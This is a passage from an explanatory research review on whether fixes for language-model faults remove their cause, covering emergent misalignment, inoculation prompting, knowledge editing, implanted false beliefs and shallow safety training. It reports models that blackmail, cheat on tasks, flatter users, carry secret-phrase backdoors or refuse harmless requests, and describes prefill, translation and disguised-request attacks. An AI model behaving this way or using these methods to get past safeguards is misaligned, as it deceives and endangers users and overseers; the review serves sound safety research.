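The second row resembles the original experiment, where GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. The models in the next three rows would all pass a test without code, although their rates with code are 95%, 27% and 0.7%.

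If the toy model is right, good examples repair more when they come from the same setting as the bad ones. OpenAI's quick repair used secure code, so it may have repaired more than the ordinary chat that Dubiński and colleagues used. But OpenAI's post gives only the score on open-ended questions, and Dubiński and colleagues did not try secure code as a repair, so nobody has reported the experiment that would settle this. A real model also has many features that training could use as a cue, and a developer may not know which one it used.

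### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer who finds a fault in a finished model usually trains it further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions (the paper reports 0% in one place and 0.1% in another), and its TruthfulQA score did not drop meaningfully. But when it had to format its answers as code, 0.41% were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions.

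The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, since three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times each. The GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code had a rate of 25% under the same instruction, so the corrective training probably removed nearly all of the fault there too. The better evidence that some of it remains is that the coding cue still produced more misbehaviour than the ordinary questions in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 with up to about 43,000 good examples, and with a different collection of good examples.

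Anthropic found much more misalignment left over in its own training. Dubiński and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned as a result. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. This fits the blackmail results, which Kutasov and colleagues also attribute to safety training that was almost all chat.

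So the laboratory and production results differ greatly in size. The gap between chat and agentic work may be wider than the gap between an ordinary question and the same question in code format. The 70% is also the highest figure among several tests, and the models had acquired the fault in a different way.

Corrective training can even introduce a fault that is mostly limited to one subject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a 2026 paper, fine-tuned four small open models on well-behaved examples from one subject at a time. Misalignment rose on questions about that subject and mostly stayed the same on other subjects. Qwen3-4B gave misaligned answers to 6.9% of questions on physical safety before any fine-tuning and 18.3% after fine-tuning on well-behaved safety examples. Fine-tuning on well-behaved examples from the other two subjects left the rate at 6.3% and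 6.7%. A developer who trained a model on well-behaved safety examples and then ran a general alignment test could easily miss the increase.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tries to keep a fault from spreading. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that if the instruction already makes a bad answer likely, training has less to change, so there is less pressure on the model to become worse in general. It also cautions that the model may learn to show the behaviour only when some trigger is present.

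Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests with the fault still inside it. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as evil. Misbehaviour under that prompt proves little, because the model is being prompted to misbehave. But harmless system prompts, including ones that called the assistant truth-seeking or honest, also produced substantial misalignment. They had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

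A reasonable-sounding request can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, with user messages that requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and found no broad misalignment. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions in a classroom setting, GPT-4.1 trained on these data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

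In another experiment, the bad data were 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among about 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on this mix without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question included a formatting instruction from the training data. Inoculation with an instruction about role-playing brought this close to zero in most of the models. Restoring the role-playing instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%.

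The controls show that the inoculation created this cue. The same role-playing instruction lowered the rate to zero in models trained without it, so the instruction does not produce the persona by itself. Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in the inoculated models. Results varied widely between training runs, though, and one harmless prompt produced rates from 0% to 90%. When the researchers inoculated with a different instruction, only close paraphrases of it worked as cues. The differences were smaller on the eight standard questions, where the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the role-playing instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models with neither inoculation nor the instruction.

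Unlike in these experiments, a model in Anthropic's reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs, which include written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features with a set of confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculating instruction told the model to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. The table shows how often the trained models, when given that instruction, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, none of which is trivia.

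| Model in training | Source of the wrong answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, different filter | GPT-4.1 | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, different filter | Its own | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
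| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved its rate of misbehaviour, and removed the misbehaviour under similar or opposite instructions. The same training at first made no difference to Qwen3-32B. The researchers had discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the training data would differ from what the model normally writes, and this left only 22% of Qwen's answers. A different filter kept 45% of them, which made the data closer to Qwen's usual output, and its rate fell to 2.3%. Training a model on its own outputs therefore seems to help most when they are only lightly filtered.

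Written reasoning also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, with a drop from 18.4% to 3.1%, but most of that improvement remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the empty markers around it. They suspect that the format alone has some effect.

These results help explain Anthropic's experience. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. The training used the model's own outputs, included reasoning, and targeted cheating on tasks, a milder behaviour than writing insecure code or imitating Hitler. But the tests left out the inoculating instruction, and a version that used rewritten transcripts instead of live training did not prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so their percentages can't be applied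 to Claude.

Developers may be able to remove a cue they know about. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) took three inoculated open models with between 8 and 32 billion weights, put the inoculating instruction back into the prompt, and trained each model to answer as it would have without the instruction. Misalignment under the instruction fell almost to zero, and rates under paraphrases and indirect versions also dropped below those of the comparison models. The method suits inoculation well because the developer wrote the instruction, but if the cue comes from a batch of bad data that nobody noticed, there is no instruction to put back.

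### How much of the fault do these fixes remove?

These fixes are still an improvement. Dubiński and colleagues say that the fixes often eliminate misbehaviour when cues are absent and reduce it when cues are present, and think they may be worth using if developers know their limits. The exception in their data is the Hitler persona, which appeared more often under the restored instruction than it ever had without inoculation.

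Whether dilution hid a fault is also debatable. The model trained on fish recipes never went through a stage of general misbehaviour that a later fix covered up. It learned a fault tied to fish from the beginning, and the good recipes shaped what it learned. Corrective training is closer to a developer's usual situation, in which the fault comes first and the fix afterwards. After that training, misbehaviour remained in about ten of 2,400 answers in the laboratory, and the case that the fault survived rests mainly on Anthropic's agentic tests, where much more remained.

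All of these tests also used faults that researchers had induced, mostly through small-scale fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for accidental cues in released models. Training data usually come in batches, each with its own style and formatting, and a model can learn to associate a behaviour with the format in which it appeared. The paper's search tool takes a description of a failure and looks for prompts that trigger it. The searches found that unintended behaviours of this kind were widespread in leading models. Most were failures such as ignoring instructions or misjudging a user's mood, and the paper did not study emergent misalignment.

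### Two faults in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults in its products, and in each case it applied a quick fix before it dealt with the cause. The first began with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

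Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation, which it called an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

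If that is right, the tendency to please users was probably there before the update, and the main reward signal had been restraining it. The new system prompt would then have changed how the faulty model expressed the tendency, and the return to the old model would have restored the restraint, but neither would have removed the tendency itself. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the company's documentation for that model as saying that system prompts have less effect on a model's output than changes in training do.

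OpenAI reported no side effects from the new prompt, which was the only fix in place for less than a day, so side effects gave no clue to the cause. The useful warning had come before the launch, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the update passed its offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the good scores and later called this the wrong decision.

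The second fault was harmless but better documented. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

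The cause was a reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the resulting text then went into the examples used to train later models, which reinforced the habit.

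OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became much rarer in the answers of GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. Someone who looked only at the earlier drop could have wrongly concluded that the problem was limited to one personality and had ended when OpenAI withdrew it.

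For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures. The instruction leaves the habit in the weights, and the post includes a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblins back. Investigators found the cause by comparing how often the habit appeared under different instructions and then checking which rewards favoured it. Side effects of the fixes again played no part. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but the post has no figures for a model trained after both changes.

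## What side effects should a fix have if it reached the cause?

The goblin habit had no obvious connection to anything else OpenAI's models did, so it was hard to predict what else would change with a fix that reached the cause. For some other faults, a tester can list beforehand which behaviours depend on the cause. Removing the cause should change those behaviours too, so a fix that changes none of them has probably left it in place. If no other behaviour depends on the cause, a precise fix should change nothing else.

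Suppose an investigator edits a model so that it gives Vienna instead of Lisbon as the city where a certain woman lives. Several other answers should change too. She should now hear German in the shops, her clock should be an hour ahead of Lisbon's, and the nearest foreign country should be Slovakia instead of Spain. Her birthplace and her mother's name should stay the same. If the model answers "Vienna" but still puts her on Portuguese time, the edit has changed little beyond that one answer.

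Suppose the investigator checks ten such consequences and finds that two have changed. If the model now uses the new address, each answer might change with a probability of 0.7, since models make mistakes. If the edit changed only the answer to the direct question, the probability might be 0.1. Two changes out of ten are then about 134 times as likely if the edit was shallow (0.1² × 0.9⁸ against 0.7² × 0.3⁸). These numbers are invented, and the true ratio would be smaller, because one gap in the model's knowledge of Austria could make several answers wrong at once. If there are no consequences to check, the ratio is 1, and unchanged behaviour favours neither hypothesis.

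### The consequences of an edited fact

Knowledge editing means replacing single facts in a model. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the weights of the feed-forward layers. ROME alters one matrix in one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. The standard tests check that the model gives the new fact, even when the question is reworded, and that its answers about unrelated subjects stay the same. A developer who checks a safety fix for the target behaviour and for side effects is running much the same tests.

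These tests leave out the facts that ought to change along with the edited one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that the model has to add, change or delete to stay consistent with it, and the edit's severity as the size of that set. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France is severe, because the Colosseum moves too and the local language changes. Giving the musician Prince one more sibling affects only a few facts about his family.

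Their benchmark, RippleEdits, takes facts from the public database Wikidata and generates about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit, none more than two steps away from the edited fact. The edit should change the answers to some questions but not others, such as who Prince's mother is after he gains a sibling. The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 XL after three kinds of edit. The third method, MEND, uses a separate network to calculate the change.

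| Question about | Should the answer change? | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | Yes | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts that combine the edit with something about the new object | Yes | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts about someone or something linked to the edited subject | Yes | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the edited subject | No | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

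The first three rows show that most of the expected consequences are missing. The last row shows that the edits also changed answers they should have left alone. The model had answered every question in that row correctly before the edits, and afterwards it got about six in ten wrong.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. The models had kept their old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they avoided the question or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. A tester who only counted changed answers would have found many and might have thought the edit had reached the cause.

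Severe edits did worst on logical consequences. When ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which many more facts depend on.

The best scores came from a method that doesn't change the model's weights. It puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" and stating the new fact in front of each question. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. The old fact is still in the weights, and the model returns to it when the sentence is removed. Missing consequences are therefore evidence against a fix, but their presence doesn't prove that the fix reached the cause.

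### Facts that hold up under pressure

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined the test of consequences with tests of whether an implanted fact holds up under pressure. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

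- the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be convincing;
- AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT;
- synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted.

The tests of consequences checked the fact indirectly, by having the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, while prompting and synthetic documents both did well. Some effects were far removed from the fact itself. For example, the false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

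Those two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models' false beliefs. They told the model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, except where it contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

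In a side experiment, the researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. With a single prompt, the documents were just paraphrases of one description. Using more prompts made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved results on tests of the fact's consequences. Two models could therefore perform the same on the target question and differ widely in how far the change had spread.

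Internal evidence can mislead too. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. After either prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probes mostly classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, even though prompted models gave up the false fact easily. A stricter probe, trained to find any feature that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones that the synthetic documents had implanted.

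Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same depth without training a new model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a tag before it, then put facts it had not been trained on in the tag. They counted an answer only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about causal consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on one fact each, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. It abandoned the facts more easily when a user pushed back.

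The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not citing the prompt, and the scores rose further. They caution that training against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. A developer who trained a fix on the consequences meant to test it would have the same problem.

These experiments implant facts in a model, whereas a safety fix usually tries to remove a fault. Comparing expected and observed consequences works in both cases, but a method that implants a fact deeply may not be equally good at removing a fault.

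### Where an edit works and where the fact is

Developers sometimes support a fix by showing that they changed the right place. If researchers trace a fault to certain weights, and changing those weights stops it, the cause seems to lie in them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on facts in GPT-J.

They located each fact with causal tracing, the method that had guided the design of ROME. For example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, but copy in the internal state from the clean run at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

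$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{noisy}}{p_{clean} - p_{noisy}}$$

If the copied state brings the probability back to 0.47, the effect is about 0.51, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each fact at various layers. At layer 6, its usual setting, ROME achieved 99% of the greatest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. It achieved more than 96% at all the other layers except the last. Many of the facts appeared to be in layers that ROME does not normally edit.

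Editing worked no better where the tracing effect was larger. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The researchers repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and on four other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to what a safety fix does. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

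Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up across many others. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that layer can control the answer, but not that the answer came from there. The researchers think tracing can still show where the model carries a fact as it works through a prompt, which is a different question from the one editing answers. They tested only short English statements of fact on two fairly small models.

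Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found signs of this overriding inside edited models. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer contribute a signal about 35 times as strong as normal. Later layers attended too strongly to that signal, while the feed-forward layers went on processing the original fact much as before. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given the true answers only 0.045. Simply swapping one fact for another should not make the model so much more confident.

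Holmov and colleagues think this explains the missing consequences, since an edit that only outweighs the old fact doesn't change the information the model relies on. They mainly measured the edited facts, so extending this explanation to related facts is an inference, though a plausible one.

### A narrow repair for a narrow fault

The same experiment provides a good example of a precise fix. The fault is a false fact that the researchers inserted with ROME or MEMIT, so they know exactly which weights changed. They also know the fault's wider effects, because they can compare the edited model with the original.

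Holmov and colleagues built a repair that uses a mask to set a small share of the edited weights to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one while removing few weights and keeping predictions close to the original model's. They trained separate masks for MEMIT and for each model. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer, and the researchers then applied them to edits not used in training.

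| Method and model | Perplexity, original | After the edit | After the repair | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 | 74% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 | 70% |

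A repair that reached the cause should undo the damage ROME did. In the first row, ROME had badly damaged GPT-2 XL's general predictions, and the repair brought perplexity about 70% of the way back. In the third row, the damage to Qwen-2.5 was slight, and the repair brought perplexity about halfway back. In the second row, ROME had hardly disturbed LLaMA-3.2, so a precise repair should hardly change its perplexity, and the repair raised it by only 0.55.

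The match isn't perfect. MEMIT's edits raised LLaMA-3.2's perplexity, and the repair raised it further when it should have lowered it. Between 18% and 32% of the unseen edits survived, and some of the reversed ones didn't restore the original model's exact top prediction. Training also penalised the masks for changing the model's predictions, which partly explains why they had few side effects. Still, each mask acts on weights the edit changed, reverses most edits it was never trained on, and removes the excess attention that made the edits work.

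Hase and colleagues' result doesn't undermine this case, because the researchers put the fault in those weights themselves and don't have to infer its location from the success of the repair. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model rarely knows its location in advance.

### Narrow and general solutions

When a fix changes a fact, we can look up in a database what else should change, but when it changes behaviour, the expected side effects depend on what the model learned from its training examples. A model can learn different things from the same examples. One trained on insecure code could learn a narrow solution, which is just to write insecure code, or a general one, which is to act against its users' interests. A safety fix raises the same uncertainty, because a model trained on good answers to blackmail scenarios could learn to avoid blackmail or to treat people decently.

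Emergent misalignment suggests that training often finds the general solution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect holds across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can change the model only through a single rank-1 adapter, as Turner, Soligo and their colleagues found in 2025. This adapter is a tiny add-on that can push a layer's output in only one direction. A small change to a model can therefore have broad effects, so the size of a fix is a poor guide to how much behaviour it should alter.

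In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that kept better general alignment while fitting the training examples equally well. This is weak evidence that ordinary training rarely reaches a narrow solution on such data. They varied only the schedule, so a narrow solution may still exist.

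They also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions alone, measured before fine-tuning, could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this also holds for corrective training, which the researchers did not test, a developer could use it to predict which other answers a fix should change.

Training can also produce the narrow solution when developers want the general one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes an attempt to shape how a model expects AI systems to behave. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini after its first training on text and, before training it in reasoning, trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that choose the responsible action. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that misbehave, and a third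 copy skipped this step.

If the documents had changed the model's general picture of how an AI behaves, the three copies should have differed wherever that picture matters. They differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents, but the gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. On five of seven chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, all three were level on average. Their scores on science questions and competitive programming did not differ significantly either. Someone who looked only at the first test and the general benchmarks would have concluded that the intervention worked and had no side effects.

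OpenAI calls these early negative results. The researchers tried only one set of documents and left out the usual safety training so it wouldn't obscure the effect. In some tests, the copy trained on documents about misbehaviour was better aligned, possibly because any training on the subject made it more prominent.

Some apparent repairs may also depend on a feature unrelated to the fault. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but response length in the training data explained most of this effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content the same, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

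### Shallow fixes with side effects

A fix can have many side effects and still miss the cause. In GPT-2 XL, ROME more than doubled perplexity, while MEMIT barely changed it. Some ROME edits ruined a model, raising its perplexity above one million. Yet both methods left the original facts in place, and small masks brought most of them back. Perplexity therefore measures how much damage an edit did, not whether it replaced the fact.

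Deeper methods can also have side effects that don't follow from what they implant. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on synthetic documents sometimes brought up the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. When asked which false claim it had recently been trained on, the model sometimes named the fact, but it did so about as often when asked for a true claim. So the fact had become too prominent, and the model was not reporting a doubt about it. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a fixed label reduced the problem without much effect on how deeply the model held the fact.

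Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on one false fact each became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Nothing in a single false fact implies this change. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. The single-fact models' scores on three general benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's.

Safety training has similar effects when a model learns to respond to how a request sounds. A model that has learned to refuse requests because they contain words like "kill" will also refuse a request to kill a stuck computer program. After extra safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly refused about twice as many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. These refusals come from a reaction to surface cues, so they don't show that training removed whatever produces harmful answers.

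*The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures a related error in training against stereotypes. Suppose a story states that a grandfather, not his grandson, forgot a password. A model trained to avoid assumptions about old people may answer that nobody can tell who forgot it. The researchers wrote 2,032 pairs of questions, each with one stereotype-related question and one contrasting question, and counted how often a model failed the first and passed the second. The rate was between 4.7% and 18.9% for the 25 models they tested and zero for human participants. Cues that suggested a safety issue raised the rate substantially.

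In the open models, Deng and colleagues found that late layers suppressed the answer that the evidence supported, and a comparison with base models suggested that this began with instruction training. The models could apparently still work out the right answer. The side effect therefore suggests that the fix blocks some outputs at a late stage, and it is not evidence that the fix reached the cause.

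## Which tests tell a precise fix from a shallow one?

Qi and colleagues' results from deepening the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat also showed why a check for side effects can't separate a precise fix from a shallow one. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They built each training response by joining the first 0 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often cut off mid-sentence, to the refusal. Half the time they used zero harmful tokens, so the response was an ordinary refusal.

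The training objective put a fifth of its weight on making the refusal more probable after whatever part of the harmful answer came before it, and the other four-fifths on making the model answer harmless instructions as it had before. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful response when the opening of a harmful answer was already in place.

| Tokens already in place | Original model | Deepened model |
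|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The two models differ greatly on this test but are about equally useful in general. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, the deepened model won 49.5% of comparisons and the original 51.8%. A developer who had only those two scores couldn't tell which model had the shallow fix. The scores are close partly by design, because most of the training objective rewarded the model for keeping its harmless answers unchanged.

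The same thing happened on newer models. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same kind of examples. With 10 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, its harmful-response rate fell from 68.5%–81.5% to 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this deeper training. With 500 such tokens in place, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused at most 1.3%. Yet on eight sets of harmless questions, the two models' refusal rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

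Four kinds of test should distinguish a precise fix from a shallow one, but each can give the wrong result for either.

### Continuing from a response already gone wrong

Prefilling a response with a bad opening detects a fix that acts only where the behaviour normally begins. After a precise fix, bad responses should be about as rare with the opening as without it, and should stay rare as the opening gets longer.

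The test can make a fix look better than it is if the openings are too short. The deepened Llama model looks nearly perfect up to 40 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tried much longer openings on models with this kind of training, the refusal rate fell steadily with length, to about 40% on average at 500 tokens. A tester should therefore keep lengthening the opening until the rate changes or the response would normally have ended.

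Supplying the opening of a model's answer can also make a fix look worse than it is, because language models tend to continue text in the way it began. Suppose a developer has stopped a model from habitually mentioning goblins, and a tester supplies an opening full of them. A model that never had the habit might well mention a few more. The tester needs to know how often such a model does so, because only a higher rate counts against the fix. This comparison matters less for dangerous instructions, where completing the answer is harmful whatever the reason.

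### Changing the context

In this test, the tester keeps the request the same but changes its wording, language, format, or the instructions that come before it. The test detects a fix that depends on how its training examples look, and it is the one that exposes conditional misalignment. A precise fix should hold in every setting where the fault used to appear.

Translating the test requests can reverse a comparison between two fixes. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares two versions of Llama-2-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. The first learned from examples of refusals and then had ordinary DPO. The second learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and then had a variant of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately. On plain harmful requests, the first version looked slightly safer, with a harmful-response rate of 6.6%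 against 8.4%. Translating the requests into other languages raised the first version's average rate to 26.4% and lowered the second's to 4.1%.

A fix can even pass the side-effect check and improve greatly on one set of harmful requests, yet remain weak on another. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained refusals into the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, but without a frozen reference model. The table gives their results for Gemma. StrongREJECT presents harmful requests in seven forms, including the plain one. WildJailbreak is a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

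| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| With written reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

By the usual standards, the version with written reasoning is an excellent fix. It cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT by about nine-tenths and refused almost no harmless requests. But it still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the disguised requests. ORPO did far better on those, at the price of refusing nearly a third of the harmless ones, so a developer who chose between the two by their side effects would have picked the weaker fix. (The comparison of methods isn't perfectly even. ORPO needs paired responses, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179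 prompts, and some of its advantage may come from the data.)

A low rate of harmful responses in a new context can mean that the model didn't understand the request. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 78.2% of plain requests but only 0.7% of encoded or encrypted ones. It had no safety training, so the rate almost certainly fell because a model this small can't decode the text. Testers should check that the model can do harmless tasks in the same format before treating a low rate as evidence of safety.

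Testers also can't try a cue they haven't thought of. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a secret phrase. The model's harmful-response rate was 7.6% without the phrase and 90.9% with it, and a tester who didn't know the phrase wouldn't have found it by rewording requests.

A test can also make a precise fix look shallow if it uses a context that would make any model misbehave, such as an instruction to play a villain. Testing a model that never had the fault in the same context, and comparing the results, guards against this error.

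### Retraining against a control

Briefly retraining a model on the old behaviour detects a hidden cause that the fix left in place. After a precise fix, the model should relearn the behaviour no faster than a control model learns it for the first time.

Such a control is hard to get. But if the fault entered with a known batch of training data, the developer may still have a copy of the model saved just before that batch, which makes a reasonable control.

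The result also depends heavily on how the tester trains the model. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a model on 100 examples that taught it to present itself as wholly obedient, then measured how often it gave harmful responses. They used warm-up in some of the runs.

| | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Deepened model | 53.9% | 37.0% |

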